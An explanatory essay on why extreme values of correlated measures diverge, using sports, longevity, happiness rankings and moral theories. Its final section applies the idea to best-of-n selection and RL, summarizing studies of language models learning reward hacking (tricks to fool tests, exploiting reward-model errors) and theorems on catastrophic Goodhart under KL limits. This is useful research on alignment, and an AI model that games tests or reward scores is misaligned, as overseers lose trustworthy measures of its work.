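NBA players average between 6 feet 6 and 6 feet 7 inches, with a standard deviation of a little over 3 inches. In *Everybody Lies* (2017), the economist Seth Stephens-Davidowitz estimated that each extra inch roughly doubles a man's chance of reaching the league. Only about one in two million men under 6 feet reach it, compared with roughly one in five over 7 feet. Pablo Torre of *Sports Illustrated* (2011) had estimated 17 percent for American seven-footers aged 20 to 40. Both figures for seven-footers are rough, because nobody has counted such men and teams used to list players' heights in shoes.

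The normal model fits part of this well. If about one man in 100,000 is good enough for the NBA, the average player is about 4.5 SD above the mean in basketball ability. The average player is also a little over 3 SD above the mean in height, so the correlation between height and ability among all men would have to be about 0.7. The model then predicts that just under one in five seven-footers would make the league, which is close to both estimates.

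The model does worse with short players. It gives men under 6 feet a chance of about one in 50 million, and it predicts an SD of only 2.2 inches among players. Real players vary more in height because teams need different things from different positions. A guard who brings the ball up the court gains less from height than a center who plays near the basket.

Among the players, the model predicts a correlation of only about 0.2 between height and ability. *Right-Tail Range Restriction* describes this problem in research on experts, where a trait can seem irrelevant because the sample covers too little of the top of the range. The heights of the league's Most Valuable Players from 2015 to 2025 are consistent with a weak link. They ranged from 6 feet 2 inches to 7 feet and averaged about 6 feet 8 inches (counting repeat winners once per award), only an inch or two above the league average.

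Chance alone can therefore explain why the tallest player is rarely the best, but there may also be a trade-off at extreme heights. Manute Bol and Gheorghe Mureșan, both 7 feet 7 inches, are the tallest men to have played in the NBA. Bol twice led the league in blocked shots but averaged under three points a game. Mureșan, who had a pituitary disorder, had a short career because of injuries. Yao Ming, at 7 feet 6 inches, was an All-Star eight times before foot injuries ended his career at 30. These cases suggest that extreme height is hard on the body, but three players are too few to show at what height another inch stops helping on average.

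### The fastest serves in tennis

These are some of the fastest serves on record in men's tennis up to 2016, with each player's best singles ranking.

| Player | Serve (km/h) | Year | Best ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Groth | 263 | 2012 | 53 |
| Albano Olivetti | 257 | 2012 | 161 |
| John Isner | 253 | 2016 | 8 |
| Ivo Karlović | 251 | 2011 | 14 |
| Jerzy Janowicz | 251 | 2012 | 14 |
| Milos Raonic | 250 | 2012 | 3 |
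| Andy Roddick | 249 | 2004 | 1 |

Groth and Olivetti hit their fastest serves at second-tier tournaments, and the men's tennis tour does not recognize speeds from those events as official records. Differences of a few kilometers per hour may also come from the radar guns.

The list supports Lewis's claim that the fastest servers were not the best players, except for Roddick, who held the record from 2004 to 2011 and had been ranked first in the world months before he set it. The others were still very good. Around 2,000 men have a singles ranking at any time, so even Olivetti reached roughly the top 8 percent.

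Among the seven players in the table, faster serves go with worse rankings, with a rank correlation of about −0.85. Little can be concluded from this, because the sample is tiny and all of the players were good enough to play professionally. Selecting only professionals would by itself produce some negative relation between the serve and the rest of the game, through collider bias.

Tennis offers better evidence of a trade-off than basketball. John Isner is 6 feet 10 inches tall and Ivo Karlović is 6 feet 11. Height lets a player hit down into the service box at a higher speed, but it makes it harder to change direction and reach low balls. Over their careers, both men won only about a tenth of the games in which their opponent served, compared with about a third for Novak Djokovic. Selection probably explains part of that gap too, but height plausibly improves the serve and harms the return,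 so some of the trade-off is likely to be real.

### Top juniors and top adults

Early success is another strong but imperfect predictor. *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) reviews 19 datasets covering 34,839 adult international top performers, including Olympic champions, Nobel laureates, leading chess players and famous composers. Its evidence on athletes covers 29,690 people tracked forward from junior competition and 20,696 traced back from senior competition.

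Of the athletes who competed internationally as juniors, 82 percent never did so as seniors, and 72 percent of those who competed internationally as seniors had not done so as juniors. Güllich and colleagues combine the two figures and conclude that international juniors and international seniors are nearly 90 percent different people. They report about the same figure for the world's top ten chess players under 14 and the adult top ten, and for top secondary school students and top university students.

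The combined figure overstates how separate the groups are. It measures overlap by dividing the number of people in both groups by the number in either. If half of all top juniors became top seniors, and half of all top seniors had been top juniors, the groups would still count as 67 percent different. Unequal group sizes exaggerate the difference further. The review finds that children in the top 1 percent on cognitive tests and adults in the top 5 percent of earners are 99 percent different people. Within one population, that figure could not fall below 80 percent even if all those children became top earners.

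Turnover on this scale is compatible with a strong correlation. Suppose that "international level" means the top 1 percent at each age, and that junior and senior performance correlate at 0.7. In the normal model, 27 percent of top juniors become top seniors, and 73 percent of top seniors come from the much larger group below. The odds of reaching the top as a senior are still 49 times as high for top juniors as for everyone else. Güllich and colleagues also found an odds ratio of 49, in seven samples with a total of 1.8 million athletes. The exact match is a coincidence, since fewer than 1 percent of real athletes reach international junior championships, but both results show a strong relationship despite low overlap.

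Direct estimates of the correlation between junior and senior performance are much lower. *Quantifying the Extent to Which Junior Performance Predicts Senior Performance*, a meta-analysis of Olympic sports, gives an average of 0.15, ranging from 0.22 in the oldest junior category to −0.05 in the youngest. Range restriction explains some of the gap, because a correlation of 0.7 among all athletes would fall to about 0.29 among the top 1 percent of juniors.

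Early results also reflect advantages that don't last. *Annual Athlete Turnover of 36% in Olympic Talent Promotion Programs* lists an early growth spurt, a birthday early in the age group's year, and a large amount of early training in a single sport. Each raises junior performance, but the effect shrinks or reverses by adulthood. A 13-year-old who wins because he is already 6 feet tall will lose that advantage over most of his rivals as they grow. So chance doesn't explain all of the turnover, and the near-zero correlations for the youngest athletes are what we would expect if differences in physical maturity matter most at that age.

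### Do the very best start out worse?

Güllich and colleagues go further and say that, at the highest levels, peak performance is negatively correlated with early performance. They compared 508 world-class athletes with 420 who reached only national class, and 330 Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry with 1,595 nominees who never won. In both comparisons, the more successful group had done worse in its early years. Adult chess players ranked in the world's top three peaked 48 rating points above those ranked fourth to tenth, but had been 62 points below them at age 14.

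The predictors of success also changed direction between juniors and adults. The better junior athletes had practiced their main sport more and other sports less. World-class adult athletes had practiced their main sport less than national-class ones, and had spent an average of nine years in childhood and adolescence on two other sports. Practice outside the main discipline differed by 0.4 to 0.6 SD in sport, science and music.

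Critics quickly suspected selection bias. In *How to rise to the very top?* (2025), Marginal Revolution asked whether the researchers were conditioning on a collider, and noted that short players seem to do well in today's NBA. The Danish blog post *Selektions bias* (2025), from Punditokraterne, quotes Michel Nivard's argument that early and adult performance are positively related in the population, and that looking only at the elite reverses the association. A reader of The Common Reader described how this might happen. Someone with poor early results needs an outstanding adult career to get into an elite sample, while someone with excellent early results can get in with a more moderate one.

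This explanation needs an extra assumption. The athletes' classes depended on their adult results, and in the normal model, selecting on adult results alone weakens the correlation with early performance but can't reverse it. Early performance must also affect who gets into the sample. A small effect is enough. Suppose that early and adult performance correlate at 0.5, and that a sample consists of the top 1 percent on

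adult performance + w × early performance.

The correlation in the sample is zero when w is only 0.08, about −0.22 when w is 0.2, and −0.55 when w is 1. The reported differences in the speed of early progress, 0.41 to 0.56 SD, correspond to correlations of roughly −0.20 to −0.27.

It's easy to see how this could happen with Nobel nominees, since a scientist who was famous early may collect nominations without doing prize-winning work. It's harder to see why it would happen with athletes or chess players, but the chess comparison includes only 24 people. If ratings at age 14 have a standard deviation of about 120 points among such players, the 62-point difference has a standard error of about 50 and could easily be chance.

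*Studying the Best Can Mislead*, a preprint on expertise research, reports simulations and long-term data from chess and athletics in which selection weakens or reverses the apparent effect of early predictors. The patterns depended strongly on who remained in the sample and how narrowly the researchers defined the elite. The preprint also emphasizes that people can reach the top in more than one way. This could matter even when selection depends only on adult results. If adult results vary more among people who develop slowly, those people could supply most of the very best performers while doing no better on average, much as the players whose results depended most on luck did in Denrell and Liu's simulation. The negative relation would then be real among the elite but still poor evidence that a slow start helps.

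Güllich and colleagues considered range restriction and regression to the mean as possible objections, and argued that neither explains a negative association or predictors that change direction. This is correct, but it doesn't address collider bias. They also acknowledge that top juniors are far more likely than other young people to become top adults.

Their advice to elite programs, that top early performance "is not a sensible selection criterion," seems too strong. A program with few places and no better information would do well to fill them with top juniors, who have by far the best odds of later success. The turnover does support keeping places open for people who improve later. The case for practicing several sports depends more heavily on comparisons among elite adults, and a better test would follow a large group of ordinary children, including those who drop out.

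### Income and length of life

In the United States, life expectancy rises with income, and Chetty, Stepner and colleagues (2016) found no income above which it stopped rising. Their paper, *The Association Between Income and Life Expectancy in the United States, 2001–2014*, matched tax records to death records covering 1.4 billion person-years. At age 40, men in the richest 1 percent could expect to live to 87.3 and men in the poorest 1 percent to 72.7, a gap of 14.6 years. For women the gap was 10.1 years.

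Income is a poor guide to how long any one person will live. Ages at death among men who reach 40 have a standard deviation of about 13 years. With that much variation, a 14.6-year gap in life expectancy between the richest and poorest men implies a correlation of only about 0.2 to 0.3, depending on the shape of the curve in between. At that correlation, we should expect almost no overlap between the richest people and the longest-lived people, even if wealth does no harm.

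Life expectancy and the logarithm of income per person are much more strongly correlated between countries than between individuals, at about 0.8, because national averages smooth out most of the luck in individual lives. Even so, people don't live longest in the richest countries. Output per person in Luxembourg is more than twice Japan's, but people in Japan live a year or two longer. Americans are also much richer than the Japanese, but live about five years less.

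Under the normal model, with 190 countries and a correlation of 0.8, the richest country has less than a 30 percent chance of also having the longest life expectancy. Chance is therefore enough to explain why the two rankings have different leaders, although some other causes are known. Almost half of Luxembourg's workers live abroad, so they add to its output but are not counted in its population. The United States has unusually high rates of obesity, drug overdose and violent death for a rich country. Neither fact suggests that higher incomes shorten lives, and American data on individuals show that people with higher incomes tend to live longer.

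### The habits of people over 95

The longest-lived people do not seem to have had especially healthy habits. For *Lifestyle Factors of People with Exceptional Longevity* (2011), Rajpathak and colleagues interviewed 477 Ashkenazi Jews aged 95 and over about how they had lived at 70. The researchers compared the answers with those of 3,164 people born in the same period who had taken part in a national health survey in the 1970s.

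| Habit or condition | Men 95+ | Men, comparison group | Women 95+ | Women, comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular exercise | 43% | 57% | 47% | 44% |
| Daily alcohol | 24% | 22% | 12% | 11% |
| Low-calorie diet | 21% | 21% | 27% | 27% |
| Obesity | 4.5% | 12% | 10% | 16% |

Divergence at the extremes does not fully explain this. In the normal model, the longest-lived people have better habits than average, though not the very best. If exercise correlates at 0.2 with length of life and half of the cohort exercises, about two-thirds of the longest-lived 5 percent should be exercisers. Among the women, who made up about three-quarters of the sample, the share was 47 percent.

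Rajpathak and colleagues suspected that people with exceptional longevity have genes that protect them from the effects of an unhealthy life. If so, habits affect lifespan less in this group than in the general population. The study's design could also hide a real effect. The people over 95 were recalling habits from at least 25 years earlier, and the comparison group had already survived to around 70, by which age many of the heaviest smokers had died. The two groups also differed in ancestry. The lower rates of obesity among the very old suggest that habits, or at least weight, still made some difference. A study of people over 95 also can't show whether exercise helps people reach 80 instead of 70, which is the more relevant question for most people.

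### The examples compared

Correlations marked "model" in this table are calculated from the normal model, not measured.

| Example | Correlation | Population | Overlap at the top | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grip and arm strength | 0.63 in similar data | 149 people in similar data | Strongest arm a few places from best grip | Chance |
| Height and basketball ability | 0.7 among all men, 0.2 in the NBA (model) | About 450 NBA players | Neither of the two tallest was ever Most Valuable Player | Chance, with a possible trade-off at extreme heights |
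| Serve speed and tennis ranking | Unknown among all players | About 2,000 ranked men | One of seven very fast servers reached No. 1 | Chance and selection, with a likely trade-off through height |
| Junior and senior sport | 0.15 measured, 0.7 to match the odds ratio (model) | More than 50,000 athletes | 18% of top juniors became top seniors | Chance and early advantages that fade |
| Income and lifespan, American men | Roughly 0.2 to 0.3, from the gap in life expectancy | Tax records covering most adults | Not reported | Chance, given the many other causes of death |
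| National income and life expectancy | About 0.8 | About 190 countries | Richest country not the longest-lived | Chance and known national differences |
| Habits and living past 95 | Close to zero for exercise and diet | 477 people over 95 and 3,164 others | Habits about the same, less obesity | Protective genes, or flaws in the comparison |

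## Measures of happiness and moral theories in extreme cases

The word "strength" covers several correlated abilities. Because they usually go together, we can say that Mike Tyson is stronger than an 80-year-old woman without comparing their arms, legs and grip separately. Comparing Tyson with another very strong man is harder, since one may have stronger arms and the other a stronger grip. In *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, Scott Alexander argued that "happiness" works the same way, and extended the idea to moral theories.

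### The happiest country depends on the question

Alexander summarized research in which different countries came out on top for each of four measures of happiness. Scandinavian countries ranked highest when people rated their lives from 0 to 10, and Latin American countries ranked highest when people reported how much positive emotion they felt. Australia had relatively low rates of depression, and African countries ranked highest on how meaningful people found their lives. Frank Martela, a Finnish well-being researcher, made a similar argument that year in the Scientific American article *Finland Is the Happiest Country in the World*.

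The top-ranked countries also differ between newer surveys. *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026) ranks 147 countries by how people rated their lives in 2023–2025. Gallup's *What Is the World's Emotional Temperature?* lists the top and bottom five countries in 2024 on ten questions about the previous day.

| Country | Rank on life rating | Results on the daily questions |
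|---|---|---|
| Finland | 1 | 2nd for least anger, 3rd for learning or doing something interesting |
| Denmark | 3 | 1st for enjoyment |
| Costa Rica | 4 | In no top five |
| Vietnam | 45 | 1st for feeling rested, least anger and least pain |
| Paraguay | 57 | 2nd for enjoyment |
| Indonesia | 87 | 1st for smiling or laughing, 3rd for enjoyment |
| Senegal | 107 | 1st for learning or doing something interesting, 2nd for smiling or laughing, 3rd for most pain |

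Alexander contrasted Finland, with high life ratings and little positive emotion, with Costa Rica, which he described as the reverse. Costa Rica no longer fits, because it has risen from 23rd on life ratings in 2023 to 4th, according to the Wellbeing Research Centre's *World Happiness Report 2026* (2026). Paraguay is now a better example. Spectrum News 13's *Global feelings of positivity return to prepandemic levels, Gallup says* (2024) reports that Paraguay tied with Panama for first on Gallup's combined index of positive experiences for 2023. Latin America still ranks high on positive emotion, with six of the top ten countries in the 2026 rankings.

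Denmark ranks near the top on both life rating and enjoyment. It leads Paraguay on enjoyment by only 93 percent to 92, well within the survey's margin of error, so which country comes first depends partly on chance in sampling. Chance can't explain the gap between their life ratings, which are 7.5 for Denmark and 6.2 for Paraguay.

Good and bad feelings also don't simply cancel out. In Senegal, 91 percent of people had smiled or laughed a lot the day before, and 61 percent had been in physical pain. Gallup's *State of the World's Emotional Health 2026* (2026) notes that positive emotions can persist alongside considerable distress. Even on a single question, which country ranks as happiest can depend on how the answers are summarized. In *What Can We Learn from the Happiest Nation in the World* (Hawkins, 2025), Martela attributes Finland's high average to its having very few deeply unhappy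 people, not many perfectly happy ones, so another country could have more people who rate their lives 10 out of 10 and still have a lower average.

Some of the divergence has known causes. Helliwell and colleagues found that a country's average income predicts how its people rate their lives, but not how much positive emotion they report, after controlling for health, social support, freedom, generosity and corruption. Having someone to rely on and feeling free to choose one's own life predict both. The two measures therefore share some causes but not others, as in the normal model. Cultural differences in how people answer surveys may add to the divergence.

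The data on meaning are harder to update because Gallup's ten questions don't cover it. Mauritius, the highest African country on life rating, ranks only 73rd, so if African countries still lead on meaning, meaning and life rating may be negatively correlated across countries. A negative correlation would be a stronger divergence than Alexander's argument requires, and it would undermine his premise that the components of happiness are positively correlated.

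Alexey Guzey makes this objection in *Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"*. He thinks the most meaningful life is a constant struggle against adversity for an important goal, so people have to give up a unit of positive emotion for each unit of meaning. This is plausible for one person deciding how to spend the next year, but it doesn't follow that people with more meaningful lives generally have less positive emotion. Good health and close friends can increase both, and Alexander's prisoner in chronic pain probably has little of either. People with similar advantages could face a trade-off even if meaning and positive emotion are positively correlated across the whole population, just as selecting students on the sum of two talents can make the talents negatively correlated among those selected.

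### How two people learn different concepts

Alexander did not want to abandon the word "happiness", because everyone agrees that a healthy millionaire with a loving family is happier than that prisoner. He imagined a child learning the word from clear examples like these. Such examples don't settle whether happiness means a good life overall or frequent pleasant feelings, so two children may learn slightly different concepts without noticing.

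Suppose life rating and positive emotion correlate at 0.5 across countries. One person scores each country's happiness by giving life rating twice as much weight as positive emotion, and another does the opposite. In the normal model, their scores correlate at 0.93. They agree about which of two random countries is happier 88 percent of the time, and almost always if the countries' scores are far apart. But they pick the same country as the happiest of 150 only slightly more than half the time.

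Alexander suggested that such people might agree on 99.9 percent of questions about happiness. If the questions compared random pairs, that much agreement would require a correlation of about 0.999995 between their measures, and they would then almost always agree about the happiest country too. His figure is more realistic for the questions people usually ask, which tend to involve clear cases.

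Alexander saw no reason to think that the components of happiness are equally important, or even that anyone can measure them on a common scale, so equal weights are hard to justify. Helliwell and colleagues leave the weighting to the people surveyed, who judge their own lives as a whole. They also prefer life ratings because these are more stable than reports of yesterday's feelings and better reflect a country's circumstances. Those are good reasons to rank countries by life ratings, but they don't show that feelings matter less.

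### The argument about moral theories

Alexander's argument about ethics has five steps.

1. People learn what "moral" means mainly from ordinary cases on which almost everyone agrees. Stealing from the poor is wrong, for example, and giving to charity is good.
2. Very different theories fit these cases. Utilitarianism (which judges acts by how much well-being they produce), deontology (which judges them by rules and duties) and religious morality all condemn the theft and approve of the gift.
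3. In extreme cases, the theories recommend very different things. In Alexander's deliberately absurd examples, utilitarianism fills the universe with rats on heroin, religious morality puts everyone in giant jeweled cubes to sing praises, and deontology makes everyone a libertarian.
4. People with enough power over the world could bring about futures like these, and would have to choose among them.
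5. Agreement about ordinary cases can't tell them which to choose, because every theory they are considering fits those cases.

He compared the theories to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. The lines share a track for many stations, so passengers can take any train to those stops, but then the lines split toward opposite ends of the map. A person whose moral sense amounts to following all the lines at once will find every destination repugnant, because each is far from where another line leads.

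The second step is only partly true, because theories also disagree about ordinary matters, such as whether it is wrong to eat meat or to lie to protect someone. Gregory Lewis's *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* (2016) offers an explanation for the agreement that does exist. Philosophers judge a theory partly by how well it matches common moral intuitions, and a theory that regularly violates them never gets serious attention. The remaining theories therefore agree about familiar cases, however different their foundations. This supports Alexander's fifth step, because a theory that passed a test on familiar cases could still imply almost anything about unfamiliar ones.

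Alexander limited his conclusion to people who, like him, think that ethics depends on our conception of morality. He told ethical naturalists, who think that moral facts exist independently of that conception, to do whatever is actually ethical. But naturalists still have to find out what that is, and if their main evidence is intuitions about ordinary cases, they have much the same problem.

### Is this a correlation at all?

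To measure the correlation between two moral theories, we need a set of cases and a score for each case under each theory. The natural candidates are possible actions or futures, scored by how good they are under each theory. But nobody has a list of all possible futures, and the correlation depends on which cases are included. Adding a million minor variations on theft would raise the correlation, since the two theories give theft similar scores.

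A theory that only sorts acts into permitted and forbidden may also have no single best act to compare with another theory's, because all the permitted acts tie for first place. One of Alexander's readers raised a deeper worry with a thought experiment about a robot that thinks the world is a grid of colored cells and dislikes the blue ones. The real world contains no such grid, so it is unclear what the robot wants. Similarly, "total happiness" might not be a real quantity that a theory could maximize.

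Even with a list and scores, imperfect correlation doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. In the normal model with a correlation of 0.5, an option at +5 SD on one theory averages +2.5 SD on the other and has only about a one in 500 chance of falling below average on it. The best future by one theory should therefore be quite good by the other. Alexander doubted that moral theories form an ellipse, because a universe of euphoric nervous tissue would be "completely abominable" from a religious perspective, not second best.

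The theories disagree because they value different things, whereas the divergence in Lewis's model of wealth comes from chance. A utilitarian and a religious believer can agree on every fact about a future and still rank it differently. Ordinary life provides a moderate amount of what each of them values, but maximizing one can eliminate the other, since matter that has been turned into euphoric tissue can't also be part of a choir. This is closer to extremal Goodhart, where a relationship changes outside the range in which people learned it, than to the tails coming apart.

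The analogy is still useful as a warning that agreement about familiar cases is weak evidence of agreement about extreme ones. It may apply less to the worst futures than to the best, since a world of endless torture would be bad under most moral theories.

### What readers proposed

In several replies to Alexander's essay, readers accepted the divergence and proposed ways to handle it. One commenter refused to answer extreme thought experiments. He saw morality as a set of rules that people built up slowly for a predictable world, and thought that people faced with a choice between two repugnant outcomes should try to prevent such choices from arising. This seems wise where it is possible, but another reader pointed out that technology has long been creating unfamiliar choices, such as those raised by factory farming. Avoiding extreme choices might also mean giving up very good futures,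 so avoiding them is itself a major moral choice.

Another reader suggested scaling the theories so that they give roughly the same scores in ordinary cases, then choosing the plan whose lowest score on any theory is highest. Suppose ordinary life scores 0 on every theory. A future that scores 100 on one theory and −50 on another loses to a modest improvement that scores 5 and 3. If keeping ordinary life is always an option, the rule never selects a plan that scores below 0 on any theory. Adding a third theory on which the modest improvement scores −10 would therefore rule out that plan too, so the result depends heavily on which theories are included.

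A commenter named Torek questioned whether Alexander really lacks a moral system for extreme cases, since he feels disgust at both outcomes instead of indifference. Another commenter, gjm, replied that an immediate reaction isn't the same as a considered judgment. People can reject a strong reaction after reflection, or reflect for a long time without reaching a view.

Gjm added that being unable to compare two options is different from considering them equally good. Someone might be unable to rank an empty world against either of two crowded ones, yet be sure that the crowded world with the higher ratio of happy to miserable people is better than the other. If they considered the empty world as good as each crowded one, they would have to consider the crowded worlds equally good.

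Gjm's reply is convincing but incomplete, because Torek's question also suggests a more hopeful reading. If someone is disgusted by both outcomes, that is some evidence that neither theory captures everything they care about, and that a mixed future would be better. If the utilitarian and the believer shared the universe, each would get a large part of what they want, unless one of them couldn't tolerate the other's share. Alexander's train-line metaphor leaves out such compromises.

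### When one option seems best for everything

Lewis's 2016 essay applies the divergence of tails to everyday arguments about where to give money. In its example, Oliver claims that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor says that she cares more about human welfare, he replies that the opera is best for that too. Lewis calls such claims suspicious convergence. Even if charities that do more for the arts also tend to do more for human welfare, one charity out of many is unlikely to be the best for both. Oliver's fondness for opera is a more likely explanation for his claim.

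Eleanor should be more suspicious when there are more options. Suppose that one advocate in five is biased and always claims a double win for a favorite cause, while the others claim one only when it is true. If there are 1,000 charities and their performance on the two purposes correlates at 0.5, the chance of a real double win is 4 percent. There is then an 86 percent chance that an advocate who claims one is biased, and only a 17 percent chance that the claim is true. With just two charities, the chance that the claim is true is 91 percent.

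Bias doesn't prove Oliver wrong, and Lewis advises Eleanor to keep listening to his arguments. But she would usually do better to look directly for good welfare charities than to start from what is best for the arts. The exception is when the outcome she wants is so hard to estimate that a proxy correlates better with it than her direct estimates do.

Lewis found the same pattern among effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do the most good. Some came to believe that the far future matters most but concluded that the animal charities they already supported were the best way to improve it, and their recommendations usually stayed the same. Lewis argued that if effects on the far future were the main reason to support these charities, donors should look for the animal charities that do most for the far future, which would probably differ from the ones that help animals most now.

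In the normal model, donors with two goals do better on average by funding the option with the highest combined score than by splitting their money equally between the best option for each goal. With 1,000 options and a correlation of 0.5, the single option averages +2.8 SD on each goal, although it is often best at neither, while the split averages +2.4 SD. To find the single option, donors must be able to measure both effects well enough. One of Lewis's readers favored the split, concluding that governments should fight poverty and climate change with separate projects, each the best for its own goal.

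The same option is more likely to be best for two purposes when there are few options, the purposes are very strongly correlated, or one factor strongly affects both. Quitting is probably the best thing a heavy smoker can do for both the heart and the lungs, because smoke damages both.

One of Lewis's examples of suspicious convergence is the claim that a vegan diet is best for animals, the environment, health and taste. A reader objected that "vegan" covers many diets, and a broad category can easily contain the best diet for several purposes. Lewis partly agreed, but still thought it surprising for the same minority of diets to keep coming first. Another reader proposed a common cause for some of the advantages. Animals use much of the energy in their feed to move and stay alive, so producing meat takes more land and water and causes more emissions than growing plants to eat. Animals can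 also suffer. This explains why the same diets might be best for animals and the environment, but it gives no reason to expect them to be the healthiest or tastiest, so those claims need separate evidence.

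## Selecting from a fixed population and optimizing to create new cases

A university that admits its highest-scoring applicants selects from an existing group without changing anyone's ability. The ability of the students it admits therefore depends on how many applicants there are at each level and how closely their scores follow their ability. If applicants learn tricks for beating the test, the population changes, and what was true of earlier applicants may no longer hold. Similarly, developers of AI systems can choose the best of several outputs from a fixed model or train the model to produce different outputs.

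### The limits of best-of-n

In best-of-n, the simpler method, a model produces n outputs for the same prompt, a proxy scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The proxy is often a reward model, a second model trained to score outputs in place of human judges. If the proxy and the goal follow the bivariate normal model with ρ = 0.5, the winner among 1,000 outputs averages +1.62 SD on the goal, the same as the top scorer among 1,000 people.

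Best-of-n can raise the probability of any output at most n-fold. An output that the model produces with probability p can win only if it is among the n draws, and the chance of that is

1 − (1 − p)^n ≤ np.

Such an output takes about 1/p draws to appear. If p is one in a million and n is 100, users will see the output for at most one prompt in 10,000, even if it has the highest possible score. This limit rises as n grows, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) warns that a larger n makes it easier to find outputs that exploit the reward model's errors.

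The same limit applies to finding good outputs. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) proves that best-of-n can match an ideal model only if the original model already produces the ideal model's answers often enough. If the original model produces each of those answers at least 1/100 as often as the ideal model does, about 920 draws are enough to come within 0.01 of the ideal model's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1. This assumes the selection score is accurate.

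KL divergence measures how far the distribution of outputs has moved. It is the average, over the new distribution, of the natural logarithm of how many times more likely each output has become, and its unit is the nat. For best-of-n it is at most

ln n − (n − 1)/n,

which is 1.4 nats for n = 10, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 12.8 for n = 1,000,000. To derive this, rank all possible outputs by their proxy scores. A random output's percentile is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, while the percentile u of the best of n has density nu^(n−1). The average logarithm of that density is the formula.

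Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. If a model has two outputs, each with probability 1/2, best-of-n can at most make the better one certain. That is a divergence of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, from the original model, but the formula's value keeps growing with n. The formula is nearly exact when every output is so rare that the same one is unlikely to be drawn twice, as with long written answers.

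### How training makes rare outputs common

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training that makes outputs with high rewards more likely. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, and look for the distribution that maximizes

average reward − β × KL divergence.

The solution multiplies each output's original probability by e^(reward/β) and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose an output with an original probability of one in a million has a reward of 1, all other outputs have a reward of 0, and β is 0.05. The rare output's multiplier is e^20, or about 485 million, so its probability rises to 99.8 percent.

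Real training happens in steps, and the n-fold limit applies to each step separately. Suppose developers repeatedly run best-of-10 and train the model to imitate the winners. Each round can raise an output's probability at most tenfold, but the next round draws from the changed model. With perfect imitation, six rounds would have the same effect as best-of-1,000,000 but require 60 draws per prompt instead of a million. Either method would raise the probability of the top-scoring output from one in a million to 63 percent.

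The rare output still has to turn up at least once at the start, which takes about a million draws, but these can be spread over 100,000 prompts. If the output is a trick that works on many prompts, such as a way to fool a test, the model can learn it on one prompt and use it on the rest, whereas best-of-n has to find it again for each prompt.

Strictly speaking, these outputs are not new, because a standard language model gives every allowed sequence of words some probability, however small (Wahi, 2026, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*). Training changes whether anyone would see a given output in a practical number of draws.

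Several experiments have found this kind of change in reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), about 3 percent of the model Qwen3-8B's solutions to a standard coding test showed signs of hacking before RL, compared with 17 percent afterwards. The RL had used different tasks, so the hacking had spread beyond the tasks used in training. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found an exploit rate of 0.6 percent for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9 percent for R1-Zero, a version of the same model after RL. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) calls this comparison suggestive because it covers one model family under one test protocol.

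RL doesn't always have this effect. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained two models on coding tasks with deliberate loopholes, and they then hacked 52 and 13 percent of the time on separate tasks. After RL on ordinary coding tasks, the rates were 0.5 and 6.4 percent, so loopholes in the training tasks seem to matter more than RL itself. The training method matters too. *SimHack* (2026) reports that the same starting model can develop very different amounts of hacking under different RL methods.

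The evidence on selection alone is mixed. A judge found hacking in only 17 of 2,300 successful attempts in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026). However, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that selection favored overrated candidates more as the number of candidates grew.

### High reward at almost no KL divergence

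The KL penalty is supposed to keep a model close to the kinds of output on which its reward model is accurate. Kwa and colleagues proved that this can fail if the error ξ in the proxy M = G + ξ has a heavy tail.

Their first theorem says that if rewards have a heavy-tailed distribution with a finite average, some other distribution has an average reward as high as you like and a KL divergence from the original as small as you like. The proof picks a high threshold t and raises the total probability of all rewards above it to c/t, for some constant c. Each of those rewards is at least t, so together they add at least about c to the average. The KL divergence is roughly

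(c/t) × ln(1/original probability of exceeding t).

For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises.

Suppose the chance that the reward exceeds t is t^(−2.5), and c is 10. With a threshold of 1,000, the new distribution exceeds the threshold 1 percent of the time instead of once in 32 million. This adds about 17 to the average reward, at a KL divergence of 0.12 nats. With a threshold of a million, the gain is the same but the divergence is only 0.0002 nats. If the tail were exponential, the same change would require a divergence of about 10 nats at either threshold.

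The second theorem covers quantities with light-tailed distributions. For these, limiting the KL divergence limits how much the average can change, and the largest possible change goes to zero as the divergence does. For a normal distribution, a divergence of d nats can move the average by at most √(2d) SD, which is 0.02 SD at 0.0002 nats.

Together, these theorems imply what Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart, in which a model gets a very high proxy reward and stays very close to the original model, but does no better than it on the goal. Such models exist if the goal has a light tail and the error a heavy one. A third theorem shows that this can happen in a language model. The model writes one piece of text at a time, and the reward depends only on the finished text, so for any distribution of finished texts, there is a set of choices at each step that produces it. None of the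 three theorems requires the error to be independent of the goal.

Kwa and colleagues prove that such models exist, but not that training will find them. When training maximizes reward minus a KL penalty, they think it more likely that reward and divergence will both grow, which could allow the goal to improve. They are more worried about training that holds KL divergence at a fixed level. To earn more reward at that level, a model has to make its hacks more extreme and reduce its divergence elsewhere, either by hacking less often or by giving up improvements in quality. Once the reward is large, giving up quality loses much less reward than hacking less often. This is an informal argument about a toy model, but it is a good reason not to treat a KL limit as a guarantee.

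### When optimization still helps

The fourth theorem is more encouraging. If the goal and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the goal has no upper limit, the average goal rises without limit as the KL penalty weakens. This happens because e^(M/β) is the product of e^(G/β) and e^(ξ/β), so the best distribution reweights the goal and the error separately. If both are normal, the average of each rises by its own variance divided by β. The goal's share of the total gain is therefore ρ², as in selection.

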